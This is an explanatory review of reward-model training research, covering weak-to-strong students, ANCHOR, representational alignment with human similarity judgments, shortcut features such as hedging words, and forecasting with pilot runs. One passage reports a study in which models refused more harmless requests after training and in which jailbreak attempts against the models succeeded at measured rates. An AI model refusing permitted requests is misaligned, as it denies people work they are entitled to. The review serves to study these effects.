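In some cases, the student's gain over its teacher disappeared on other datasets. A Llama student trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data beat its teacher by 3.1 points on held-out pairs from the same dataset, but only matched it on RAIL, another harmlessness dataset. The paper's title overstates how common this is, since ordinary students beat their teachers in 22 of the 24 tests on unfamiliar datasets. The more general problem is that gains on familiar data poorly predict gains on unfamiliar data. The correlation between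 a student's gain on familiar data and its average gain on the other two datasets is about 0.35, calculated from the published results for the twelve ordinary students. It drops to almost zero without the one student that scored well below its teacher on familiar data.

Le and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning pulls the representations toward whatever is peculiar to the training data. Their method, ANCHOR, penalizes the model for moving away from its pretrained representations, in nearly the same way as Yang and Park's. The penalty applies to the final layer, averaged over the reply's tokens, and uses a frozen copy of the student from before training as the reference.

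The table shows the Llama models trained on HelpSteer3, a helpfulness dataset. For the last two rows, Le and colleagues froze the finished reward models and trained a linear probe on HelpSteer3's correct labels.

| Accuracy (%) | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 74.0 | 53.0 | 63.9 |
| Student, ordinary training | 75.7 | 54.4 | 68.7 |
| Student, ANCHOR | 77.6 | 61.2 | 71.8 |
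| Same model, correct labels | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 |
| Probe on ordinary student | 71.1 | 55.1 | 69.3 |
| Probe on ANCHOR student | 75.2 | 60.0 | 70.3 |

With ANCHOR, probes read preferences 4.1 points better on HelpSteer3, 4.9 on Anthropic Helpful and 0.9 on UltraFeedback, and the reward models themselves improve on all three. This fits the idea that ordinary training damages features that would have transferred. But the results lack the comparison a developer would need, a probe of the base model before training, so we can't tell whether ANCHOR preserved readable preferences or helped to create them. The probes also do worse on HelpSteer3 than the reward models' own heads, even though the probes learned from correct labels and the heads are presumably linear too. The probes may have read a different part of the representation or overfitted, so their scores probably understate how much information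 about preferences the representation contains.

The weakest of the three penalty strengths tested worked best. A strong penalty kept the representations closer to the originals but left less room to learn the preferences. ANCHOR failed in some cases. The Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 scored 56.8 percent on Anthropic Helpful, below its teacher's 59.4 percent. A Qwen model trained on correct labels also scored below the teacher, at 58.4 percent, so the teacher's mistakes can't fully explain the shortfall.

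Most of the drop in performance on unfamiliar data comes from the change of dataset rather than from weak labels. Averaged over all the transfers, an ordinary student scored 6.4 points below a strong model trained on the new dataset's correct labels. A strong model trained on the old dataset's correct labels was already 5.2 points below that model, so weak labels account for the remaining 1.15 points. ANCHOR cut that remainder to 0.23, but its students were still 5.4 points behind. Le and colleagues didn't report results for ANCHOR with correct labels, which would show whether it can also reduce the drop caused by changing datasets.

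Some of that larger part may be impossible to foresee from any base model. Preferred replies average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful, although people labeled both. The datasets differ both in their texts and in what their labelers wanted. A probe can show that a base model encodes brevity and thoroughness, but not which of them the next labelers will prefer.

Preserving the base model's representations may also preserve its leanings. Christian and colleagues scored reward models trained with Yang and colleagues' text loss, which also protects pretrained features, and still found a striking gap between Llama and Gemma after more than 630,000 preference pairs. In their own runs, about 100,000 pairs had counteracted the gap. They caution that only a targeted experiment could show whether the text loss is responsible. Le and colleagues measured accuracy, not values, so it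 is unknown whether ANCHOR also preserves the base model's leanings. A developer who plans to use such a penalty has more reason to compare the candidate base models' next-token probabilities first.

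## Are human values easier to learn from human-like representations?

Probes test only for variables that somebody thought to name. Another advance check, which doesn't require naming variables, is to compare the things people find similar with the things the base model represents as similar. If people group actions by how much harm they do and the model groups them by topic, the two sets of similarities will differ, even if nobody has labeled any action as harmful.

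Let $k_H(i,j)$ be the average similarity that people give to items $i$ and $j$, and $k_M(i,j)$ the similarity of the model's representations of them. Representational alignment is the correlation between the two over all pairs:

$$R = \mathrm{corr}_{i<j}\big(k_H(i,j),\, k_M(i,j)\big).$$

$R$ is computed from ranks. It is 1 when people and the model put all the pairs in the same order, and about 0 when the two orders are unrelated.

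### What a person notices

*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky et al., 2023) argues that an observer who ignores which concepts a person is using will draw the wrong conclusions about what that person wants. For example, someone who has not noticed a bike lane may stand in it, and an observer who assumes they know about the lane might conclude that they want to be hit by a bicycle.

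Their setting is inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behavior to a reward. Given a path $\zeta$ made up of actions $a_t$ in situations $s_t$, the standard method computes

$$P(R \mid \zeta) \propto P(R)\prod_t \pi_{R,T}(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where $R$ is now a candidate reward, $T$ describes how actions really change the situation, and $\pi_{R,T}$ is how someone would act who wanted $R$ and understood $T$. Rane and colleagues replace $T$ with $\tilde T$, the person's own simplified picture of the situation, and infer $R$ and $\tilde T$ together.

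In their example, Alice prefers a bakery's coffee to a fast-food place's. Sometimes the bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through unlocked buildings, and she may not know they are unlocked. Suppose she visits the bakery once, when a street leads there, and the fast-food place twice, when the bakery is in the courtyard. Suppose also that she picks her favorite 90 percent of the time (an invented figure) when both places seem reachable, and that when only one seems reachable, she goes there.

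| Alice prefers | Knows the buildings are open | Probability of the three visits |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 |
| Fast food | Yes | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 |
| Bakery | No | 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.900 |
| Fast food | No | 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.100 |

An observer who takes her knowledge for granted uses only the first two rows and is 90 percent sure she prefers fast food. An observer who starts by treating all four rows as equally likely is 83 percent sure she prefers the bakery.

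The same thing happened in simulated mazes. When the walker did not notice the shortcuts and preferred the goal behind them, the standard method confidently chose the wrong goal and the joint method chose the right one. Rane and colleagues also showed the paths to 100 people. In this hard case 70 percent named the right goal, compared with 98 or 99 percent in the other three cases. People's answers correlated at 0.97 with the joint method's and 0.76 with the standard method's, but over only four cases. The instructions had warned participants that walkers might overlook the shortcuts, so the experiment shows that people can take this into account when they know about it, but not how often they would think of it themselves.

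The paper also gives an upper limit on how much worse a policy can be if the observer ignores the person's picture of the situation. The limit is proportional to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the weight on each step relative to the one before. This expression is 90 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 9,900 for $\gamma = 0.99$. Large errors are therefore possible, but the limit doesn't measure how common they are.

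The successful observer knows about the open buildings and considers that Alice may not, so it doesn't see the city as she does. The example is therefore a better argument for modeling what people notice than for representing the world exactly as they do. In reward training, if a labeler picks a reply without noticing its error, the choice is not evidence that they prefer errors.

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, extend the argument to values in general. They give the example of a young child who thinks a taller glass always holds more juice, and so will find it hard to agree with an adult on a fair split. They also warn that similar representations do not guarantee that a model uses concepts as humans do.

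### How similarity carries values to new actions

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, argue more directly that representational alignment helps with learning a reward. Their learner uses Gaussian process regression, a method that predicts the score of something new from its similarity to things with known scores:

$$\hat y = K_*^\top K^{-1} y .$$

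Here $y$ holds the known scores, $K$ the similarities among the known actions, and $K_*$ the similarities between known and new actions.

Suppose people score stealing from a shopkeeper at 10 out of 100 and buying a coffee at 90, 40 points below and above the midpoint. A learner must predict the score for a new action, refusing to pay a taxi driver. If the two known actions have no similarity to each other, $K$ drops out and the prediction is the sum of their distances above or below the midpoint, each weighted by that action's similarity to the new one. On a scale where 1 means identical, a learner that rates the new action 0.8 similar to stealing and 0.2 similar to buying coffee predicts $0.8 \times (-40) + 0.2 \times 40 = -24$, or a score of 26. A learner that groups actions by whether they involve paying for a service might reverse the two similarities, in which case it predicts 74 and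 will probably try the action.

To show that errors grow as alignment falls, Wynn and colleagues treat similarities as random numbers with the same spread $\sigma$ for people and model. The standard deviation of the difference between the two is then $\sigma\sqrt{2(1-R)}$. For two known actions that are equally similar to the new one, with similarity $c$ to it and $d$ to each other, the prediction becomes

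$$\hat y = \frac{c\,(y_1+y_2)}{1+d}.$$

If the model's estimate of $c$ is off by $\varepsilon$, its prediction changes by $\varepsilon\,|y_1+y_2|/(1+d)$. An equal error in $d$ changes the prediction less. How a model relates new actions to known ones should therefore matter more than how it relates the known ones to each other.

These assumptions are strong. The taxi mistake can't arise if the new action is equally similar to both known ones, because scores of −40 and +40 would cancel and the error would be zero however wrong the similarities were. "Error" here also means distance from what a learner with human similarities would predict, not from people's actual values, so the argument works only if human similarities predict human values well.

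### Fifty actions and ten values

Wynn and colleagues tested the idea with a bandit task, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options and learns only the reward of its choice. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as "Steal a quarter from the store keeper", based on the justice part of the ETHICS benchmark. Each action has a score from 0 to 100, and a score below 50 counts as bad. At each of 1,000 steps, the agent chooses from ten of the available actions and receives the chosen action's score plus a little noise.

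In a first round with simulated values, better-aligned agents earned more reward and took fewer bad actions, with correlations of 0.65 to 0.75 for reward and −0.70 to −0.80 for bad actions. But the researchers computed the "human" similarities in this round from the same scores the agent had to learn. Corrupting the similarities removed information about the reward, so worse learning was almost guaranteed.

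The round with human data is a fairer test. Two hundred people rated the similarity of the 1,225 pairs of actions, and another 200 scored the actions on ten values, with 20 people for each value. The agents' similarities came from 20 language models, using text embeddings for 16 and prompted ratings for the other four, which were GPT models. Each agent learned from 25 actions, then chose among the other 25 without further learning. The table shows how representational alignment correlated with the results.

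| Value | Reward while learning | Bad actions while learning | Reward on new actions | Bad actions on new actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.63 | −0.69 |
| Integrity | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.61 | −0.51 |
| Loyalty | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.60 | −0.56 |
| Social status | 0.13 | −0.19 | 0.55 | −0.66 |
| Compassion | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.53 | −0.56 |
| Popularity | 0.24 | −0.20 | 0.45 | −0.58 |
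| Honesty | 0.08 | −0.12 | 0.41 | −0.29 |
| Fairness | 0.15 | −0.18 | 0.35 | −0.34 |
| Enjoyability | 0.31 | −0.15 | 0.23 | −0.22 |
| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.17 | −0.24 | 0.22 |

Greater alignment was associated with better choices among new actions for nine of the ten values. As the theory predicts, the correlation between alignment and reward on new actions was stronger when the researchers measured alignment only between known and new actions. For morality, the correlation was 0.77, compared with 0.50 for alignment among the known actions.

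The evidence for safer learning is weaker. For four values, including morality and compassion, better-aligned agents took more bad actions while learning. Wynn and colleagues explain that most of these actions fell just below the cutoff, and that better-aligned agents took far fewer severely bad ones. For difficulty, better-aligned agents made worse choices among new actions, perhaps because difficulty depends on the person.

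The sample is also small. With 20 independent models, a correlation of 0.63 would have a 95 percent interval of about 0.26 to 0.84, but many of these models are closely related. General ability could explain part of the pattern, since GPT-4 had the highest alignment (0.40) and Doc2Vec, a much older method, tied with one other model for the lowest (0.06).

Wynn and colleagues changed alignment directly by blending each model's similarities with the human ones, which improved every model's results. But people had rated the similarity of all 50 actions, including the 25 that the agent had not yet tried, and they may have called two actions similar because both seemed wrong. If so, the blend could have given the agent information about which untried actions were wrong.

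Nine chat models chose actions from a written list of past rewards. They made so few bad choices that there was little variation in reward for alignment to predict, and the correlation between alignment and reward was only 0.1.

### What one number can hide

Suppose a variable $w$, such as whether a reply's confidence fits its answer, accounts for a share $s$ of the variation in human similarity judgments and is unrelated to the rest. A model that matches people on everything except $w$ has an alignment of $\sqrt{1-s}$, and a model that represents only $w$ has an alignment of $\sqrt{s}$. If $s$ is 10 percent, these alignments are 0.95 and 0.32. A reward that depends on $w$ would be easier to learn from the second model, even though its alignment is lower.

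Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) prove in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* that several popular similarity scores equal the average agreement between the best linear readouts from two representations, taken over many possible targets. For a single target $z$, the agreement is $z^\top K_X K_Y z$, where $K_X$ and $K_Y$ are the two normalized similarity matrices. Agreement on the worst target can be far below the average. Since a reward is a single target, a high similarity score doesn't guarantee that the two readouts of it will agree.

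Averaging is more likely to hide harder variables. *Representation biases* (2025) describes a network trained to report both an easy, linear feature of its input and a hard, nonlinear one. Most of its units responded to the easy feature, although the network computed both. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) adds that such biases can make two systems look either more or less alike than their computations are. Since $w$ is a nonlinear combination of correctness and admitted doubt, a similarity score could easily miss it.

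For learners like Wynn's, there is also a theory of which rewards are easy to learn, and human similarity plays no part in it. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, split the learner's similarity matrix into patterns, from the most to the least prominent. If $p_j$ is how much of the target lies along pattern $j$, then

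$$C(m) = \frac{\sum_{j \le m} p_j}{\sum_j p_j}$$

is the share that the first $m$ patterns capture. Without label noise, a target with a higher $C(m)$ for every $m$ has a lower relative error at every size of training set. With one type of kernel, telling handwritten 0s from 1s took fewer examples than telling 8s from 9s, and $C(m)$ rose faster for the 0s and 1s.

By this account, human-like similarities help only as far as they fit the reward. Wynn and colleagues' control experiment supports this. When the reward was the length of an action's description, agents that used human similarities averaged 70 points while learning, and agents that compared lengths averaged 80. A developer who already has labels for the reward could compute $C(m)$ from the base model and skip the human similarity ratings. The ratings are more useful when the reward isn't settled yet, because the same ratings can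 be used for many rewards.

### Making representations more human-like

*SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) provides direct evidence on rewards in robotics. The researchers showed people three movements of a robot arm at a time and asked which two were most alike. They trained a network to represent similar movements close together, then used it to learn rewards from preferences. In simulation, with enough similarity answers, these rewards predicted new preferences better than rewards built on networks pretrained on preferences. With ten real participants, the rewards predicted preferences better than those built on a random network, but by much less than in simulation. The similarity answers also helped predict the preferences of a person who hadn't answered any similarity questions. However, the researchers had told participants which two features mattered, so the study doesn't show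 that similarity questions can uncover features nobody has named.

For language models, the results depend on how success is measured. Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, trained four models on about 250,000 human moral judgments in two ways. One method trained the models to represent actions as similar when people had judged them alike, and the other used DPO to teach them the judgments themselves. DPO reached 69 to 78 percent accuracy but left the models' representational alignment with people almost unchanged, at around 0.05. Similarity training raised this alignment to between 0.24 and 0.28 but improved the judgments only slightly or not at all. A model can evidently learn to give human judgments without representing actions as similar in the way people do, at least by this measure.

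The order reversed on attempts to trick the models into harmful replies. In Qwen3 8B, similarity training cut the attacks' success rate on one benchmark from 26 to 15 percent, whereas DPO raised it by 11 percentage points. Part of the gain may come from general caution, because the three Qwen models also refused more harmless requests after similarity training. A control trained on shuffled judgments produced between a fifth and two thirds of the same reduction. The study tested fine-tuning, not reward models, but it suggests that alignment could matter for unfamiliar inputs even where held-out accuracy shows no benefit.

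*Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) compared 491 vision models and found a U-shaped relationship between alignment with people and learning from a few examples. The most aligned models learned best, but the least aligned did better than those in the middle. The paper's theory predicts a U-shape because a learner that reliably disagrees with its teacher can reverse the teacher's answers. However, the low point is at 50 percent agreement in the theory and near the average model's alignment in the data. All the models of one design, BEiT, had very low alignment but learned well, so the left side of the U may partly reflect the design of particular models. Alignment explained about 20 percent of the variation in how well models learned from one example per class.

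Comparing the model's own representations of different values may be more useful for forecasting side effects. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained four base models on 49 values one at a time, by DPO and by example replies, and measured how each run changed the model's behavior on 66 values. Before training, they represented each value by the average difference in activations between replies that support it and replies that oppose it. The similarity between two values' representations had a correlation of 0.45 with how far training on one shifted the other, compared with 0.05 for the similarity of their written descriptions. A symmetric measure of this kind could reach a correlation of at most 0.89.

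A developer could use this before reward training to see which other values a reward for compassion, for example, might raise or lower, although nobody has tested it on reward models. It would be less useful for choosing a base model, because the similarities between values were nearly the same in all the models tested, with an average correlation of 0.84.

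## How should the check be run for a new reward, and when is a pilot run better?

Suppose a developer wants a reward for warranted doubt, plans to buy 20,000 preference pairs, and has to choose between two base models, A and B. The figures in this example are invented, but the studies that guide the decisions are real.

### Rivals and contrast pairs

The developer first lists the target and its rivals. The target is $w$, whether a reply's confidence fits its answer. The known rivals are hedging words and length, and an automated search may find others. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a pipeline that looks for shortcuts in text classifiers and tests whether they affect the output. On a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, it found six features that both BERT and RoBERTa exploited and three that only BERT exploited. Since a rival that harms one base model may not harm another,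 the developer should test the list on each candidate.

Next, the developer buys a trial batch of 400 pairs, mostly about hard questions, to see how well each rival predicts the labels. *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2022) uses a z-statistic for this kind of measurement:

$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}} .$$

Here $\hat p$ is the share of $n$ pairs in which the reply with the feature wins, and $p_0 = 1/2$ is the share we would expect if the feature didn't matter. In 300 of the pairs, only one reply contains hedging words, and that reply wins 288 times, so $z$ is about 16. The longer reply wins 264 of the 400 pairs, so $z$ is 6.4. A $z$ above 2 is unlikely to arise by chance, so both rivals, hedging words and length, need attention.

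In 8 of the 400 pairs, the labeler chose a plain right answer over a hedged right answer. These are contrast pairs because both replies are correct, but $w$ favors one and hedging words favor the other.

A script then generates examples for the probes. Each reply is correct or incorrect, admits doubt or doesn't, uses hedging words or doesn't, and is short or long, which gives sixteen kinds of reply. Some admit doubt without hedging words ("The sources disagree, but most give Canberra"), and others use hedging words without admitting doubt ("Perhaps you'll enjoy knowing that it's Canberra"). The script generates four of the sixteen kinds for each of 2,000 questions, half of them about obscure facts, for a total of 8,000 replies.

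### Reading the probe scores

The developer splits the examples by question and fits linear probes to the last token's representation at the final layer, with the usual controls. These are the invented results:

| Feature | Word counts (%) | Model A (%) | Model B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging words | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Admitted doubt | 90 | 97 | 97 |
| Correctness | 50 | 84 | 88 |
| $w$ | 50 | 66 | 86 |
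| $w$, obscure facts only | 50 | 55 | 78 |

Model A's 66 percent on $w$ is well above chance, but the model could reach it without encoding $w$. A simple rule that treats every reply admitting doubt as having the right confidence would be correct for half of those replies. Going by correctness for the rest works 84 percent of the time, so the rule averages 67 percent. The same rule would get 69 percent with model B, so B's 86 percent is good evidence that its representation contains the combination.

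For model B, the developer also measures description length. With the code lengths from the earlier example, 430 bits for hedging words and 715 for $w$, the ratio is 0.60. If Lovering and colleagues' hypothesis holds, the training data will need evidence against hedging words. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) gives another reason for caution. It describes experiments by Hermann and Lampinen in which image models given two equally predictive features typically favored the one that was easier to decode linearly before training. Some models relied on a less predictive feature because its relationship to the labels was linear and the more predictive feature's was not.

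By the bit-counting inequality, about 26 contrast pairs must contradict the hedging rule for $w$ to be the shorter description of 20,000 labels. Experiments suggest planning for many more. In the two reinforcement learning tasks from Cruz and colleagues with the closest ratios, 0.57 and 0.65, GPT-2 needed counterexamples in 5 percent and 1 percent of its prompts, respectively. Those rates would mean 1,000 or 200 of 20,000 pairs.

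At the trial batch's rate of 2 percent, the full purchase would contain about 400 contrast pairs. That estimate is based on only 8 pairs, so the true number could easily be anywhere from 170 to 780. The developer could add about 630 scripted pairs, with labels from an answer key, to raise the expected share of contrast pairs to 5 percent.

Buying more pairs from the same source is a less dependable solution. *Selective Tie Learning* draws on a theoretical result that a model can keep relying on a spurious feature even with unlimited data, because the reliance comes from how features occur together in the source. The bit-counting estimate instead implies that a large enough purchase would include enough contrast pairs, but scripted pairs help in either case.

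The table lists reasonable next steps for the developer after different results. These rules are based mostly on studies of fine-tuning in general and have not been tested as a procedure for rewards, so they are a starting point.

| Result of the check | What it justifies |
|---|---|
| Probes read neither correctness nor $w$ well | Change the base model |
| Probes read correctness and doubt but not $w$ (model A) | Prefer a base model that encodes $w$; if there is none, try a pilot run that updates the whole network |
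| Probes read $w$, but a rival is easier to extract and contrast pairs are scarce (model B) | Add contrast pairs, then train |
| $w$ is at least as easy to extract as its rivals | Train, and keep some contrast pairs for testing |
| Labelers choose the rival's favorite in contrast pairs | Fix the labels, because a different base model won't help |

### Letting a model choose the examples

Scripted contrast pairs work for warranted doubt because the questions have known answers. For a quality like tact, the developer would have to find the pairs among ordinary replies, and a pretrained model can help with the search. In *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned classifiers on a few labeled examples, then repeatedly labeled the examples each classifier was least sure about and retrained it.

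In one task, a classifier had to distinguish land birds from water birds after training on pictures in which 95 percent of the birds appeared on a matching background. Its predictions were often uncertain for birds on mismatched backgrounds, and those pictures show whether the bird or the background determines the label. Choosing uncertain examples to label took a fifth as many labels to reach the final accuracy of random selection, and was 11 points more accurate with the same number of labels. On three other datasets, random selection needed 1.3 to 1.8 times as many labels.

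The method either did not help or did harm when the network had no pretraining. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that pretraining helps by making both the target and rival features easier to separate linearly, but their evidence is modest. A linear classifier identifying both bird type and background averaged 40 percent accuracy on the pretrained network and 31 percent on an untrained one. Chance was 25 percent. The method also failed on tissue slides and satellite images, which look very different from the pretraining pictures. It requires fairly clean labels, which preference data often lack, and can only find contrast examples that are already in the pool.

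A reward model counts as uncertain about two replies when it gives them similar scores. If the model already relies heavily on hedging words, it will score the hedged reply in a contrast pair well above the other, so a search for uncertain pairs will miss the examples that are most needed.

*Selective Tie Learning* uses the opposite signal. If two replies are known to be equally good, a large score gap $m$ between them reveals a bias. For replies that differ by a given amount, training on the tie produces a correction proportional to $\tanh(m/2)$. This is 0.10 for a gap of 0.2 and 0.76 for a gap of 2, so the correction is more than seven times as strong for the larger gap.

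The paper tested this by training Llama 3.2 1B with DPO to recommend hotels, then reversing the misleading correlations in the test data. Training with the 300 ties that had the largest gaps gave higher accuracy than training with 750 random ties. In a second task, which planted emojis in safe and unsafe replies, 500 chosen ties did better than 750 random ones. Measuring the gaps requires a model already trained on the preferences, so this method needs at least a pilot run.

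*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) provides direct evidence on rewards, though for robot arms. The robot starts with a list of features, such as distance from a person or a laptop, and learns from demonstrations how much weight to give each one. The method keeps the weights that were estimated well, treats those estimated poorly as unknown, and sets those of irrelevant features near zero. It then asks people to compare the two movements that should provide the most information. In simulation, after five questions, the resulting rewards were on average 13 percent better than those from standard question selection.

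In Merker and colleagues' study with twelve people, telling participants which feature the robot was unsure about also improved the reward. But in simulations with one poorly taught feature, the benefit of focusing on that feature peaked early and then declined, because the answers didn't show how to balance it against the others. One participant in the study was unsure how much priority to give the feature they were told about. A developer who asks labelers to judge only doubt could have the same problem, since the reward must also weigh doubt against correctness. Merker and colleagues start from a list of features rather than a pretrained representation, so their results don't show whether an advance check could identify the features to ask about.

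### Forecasting from the first hundred steps

A pilot run trains a model briefly to see how the full training is likely to go. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes a forecasting tool built from more than 1,300 fine-tuning runs of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a post-trained model. The runs used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights, and varied in dataset, label noise, learning rate and batch size. The tool predicts each run's final accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects.

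The method uses 24 measurements. Fourteen are available before training, including the size of the dataset, the share of near-duplicates, and how unlikely the text is under the pretrained model. The other ten come from a 100-step pilot and include how fast and how steadily the loss falls. A set of small decision trees combines all 24 into a forecast. The table compares the method's error on 370 held-out runs with that of other methods.

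| Basis of the forecast | Error (RMSE, percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Extending the pilot's loss curve in a straight line | 7.43 |
| How surprising the pretrained model finds the data | 6.58 |
| The 14 measurements made before training | 3.50 |
| The 10 pilot measurements | 3.38 |
| How fast the loss falls in the pilot | 3.33 |
| Results of smaller models (ProxyLM) | 2.11 |
| All 24 measurements | 1.47 |

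The pilot and the earlier measurements complement each other. But the final scores had a standard deviation of about 17 points, judging by the published errors and shares of variance explained, and more than half of the held-out runs ended below 50 percent. Much of the task was therefore recognizing runs that would damage the model. Reward models can differ much less. Among Eisenstein and colleagues' largest reward models, the standard deviation was only 0.6 points, so an error of 1.47 points would be too large to rank them.

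The way the runs were split may also partly explain the small error. Luo and colleagues appear to have divided them at random, although many used variants of the same few datasets, so a held-out run could closely resemble one the tool had learned from. When they built new versions of the tool from 400 runs of Llama 3 8B and 450 of a small Qwen model, the errors were 5.02 and 3.75 points, still lower than ProxyLM's 6.76 and 4.00.

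If a successful run is one that scores above 55 percent, screening with the tool's forecasts would send 36 percent of the candidates to full training, keep 94.5 percent of the successful ones, and save 58 percent of the computing time. A pilot takes about 8 minutes, compared with roughly 3 GPU-hours for a full run. But a developer who first had to produce the 1,300 runs would use about 3,900 GPU-hours, and would need to screen more than 2,200 candidates to save that much.

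The tool can also suggest what is wrong with a run. It flagged unstable training, duplicates and outliers in a run that scored 20.2 percent. The score rose to 48.7 percent after the researchers lowered the learning rate, changed other optimizer settings and cleaned the data. Because they made these changes together, we don't know which ones mattered.

### What can be known before training

Luo, Wang and Tang (2026), in *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction*, ask how long a pilot should be. They divide the expected squared error of the best possible forecast after $c$ training steps into two parts:

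$$L(c) = L_{\text{int}} + V(c), \qquad V(c) \approx K c^{-\alpha} .$$

$V(c)$ is the uncertainty that observing the rest of training would remove, and $L_{\text{int}}$ is the uncertainty that would remain even then. An advance check can use only what is known at step zero. If the error at step zero is already close to $L_{\text{int}}$, a pilot run can reduce it very little.

If each step costs as much as $\kappa$ units of squared error, the best length for a pilot is

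$$c^* = \left(\frac{\alpha K}{\kappa}\right)^{1/(\alpha+1)} .$$

With invented values of $K = 400$ and $\kappa = 0.04$, this gives 100 steps for $\alpha = 1$. If uncertainty falls more slowly, with $\alpha = 0.5$, it gives about 290 steps.

The experiments compared forecasts based on information available before training, on a pilot (the early steps of training), and on both, across five kinds of task and several models of up to 8 billion parameters. In sentiment classification, the prior information was nearly enough for a good forecast. Pilot data helped mainly on tasks like math word problems, where they added a lot. With very noisy labels, neither source helped much. However, Luo, Wang and Tang sorted tasks into these three groups by their fitted values of $\alpha$ and $L_{\text{int}}$, so the clear differences in $\alpha$ between the groups partly result from the sorting.

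A 25-step pilot put 69 percent of tasks in the same group as the full analysis, and a 100-step pilot did so for 90 percent. Extending the pilot to 200 steps used 71 percent more resources and barely changed the grouping. The full analysis used 1,500 runs for each combination of task and pilot length, so a developer couldn't repeat it for a single reward.

Both papers forecast scores on benchmarks such as MMLU and TruthfulQA, not the quality of a reward. How useful a pilot is for a reward probably depends on how the developer measures success. Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models differed from each other much more on new replies than on held-out pairs, so the developer should test a pilot on new replies as well as on contrast pairs.

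### Choosing between a check and a pilot

The advance check has only a small advantage in computing. It requires one pass through the network for each of the 8,000 scripted replies. A 100-step pilot with 32 pairs per step processes 6,400 replies, but training on a reply takes roughly three times as much computing as reading it, so the pilot needs about 2.4 times as much in total. The difference in labels is larger, because the pilot uses 3,200 preference pairs and the check uses none.

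A pilot run is better when the developer already has labels, when no script can produce examples of the target, or when every candidate passes the check. It is also better for model A, where training would have to build $w$ from correctness and doubt. Repeated small fine-tunings on different labels, as in the Othello study, could show which distinctions a candidate tends to build on.

A very short pilot can make a rival feature look more dangerous than it will be at the end of training. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, for a simplified model of a neural network, that the network initially learns a spurious feature faster than the intended one if the spurious feature is strong and common enough. The developer should therefore test the pilot at several points, using contrast pairs left out of its training.

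Suppose model B ranks 12 percent of 400 such pairs correctly after 50 steps, 35 percent after 100 and 58 percent after 200. The standard error is at most 2.5 points, so the improvement is real, and the developer has good reason to continue. If accuracy were still 12 percent after 200 steps, adding contrast pairs before starting the full run would make more sense.
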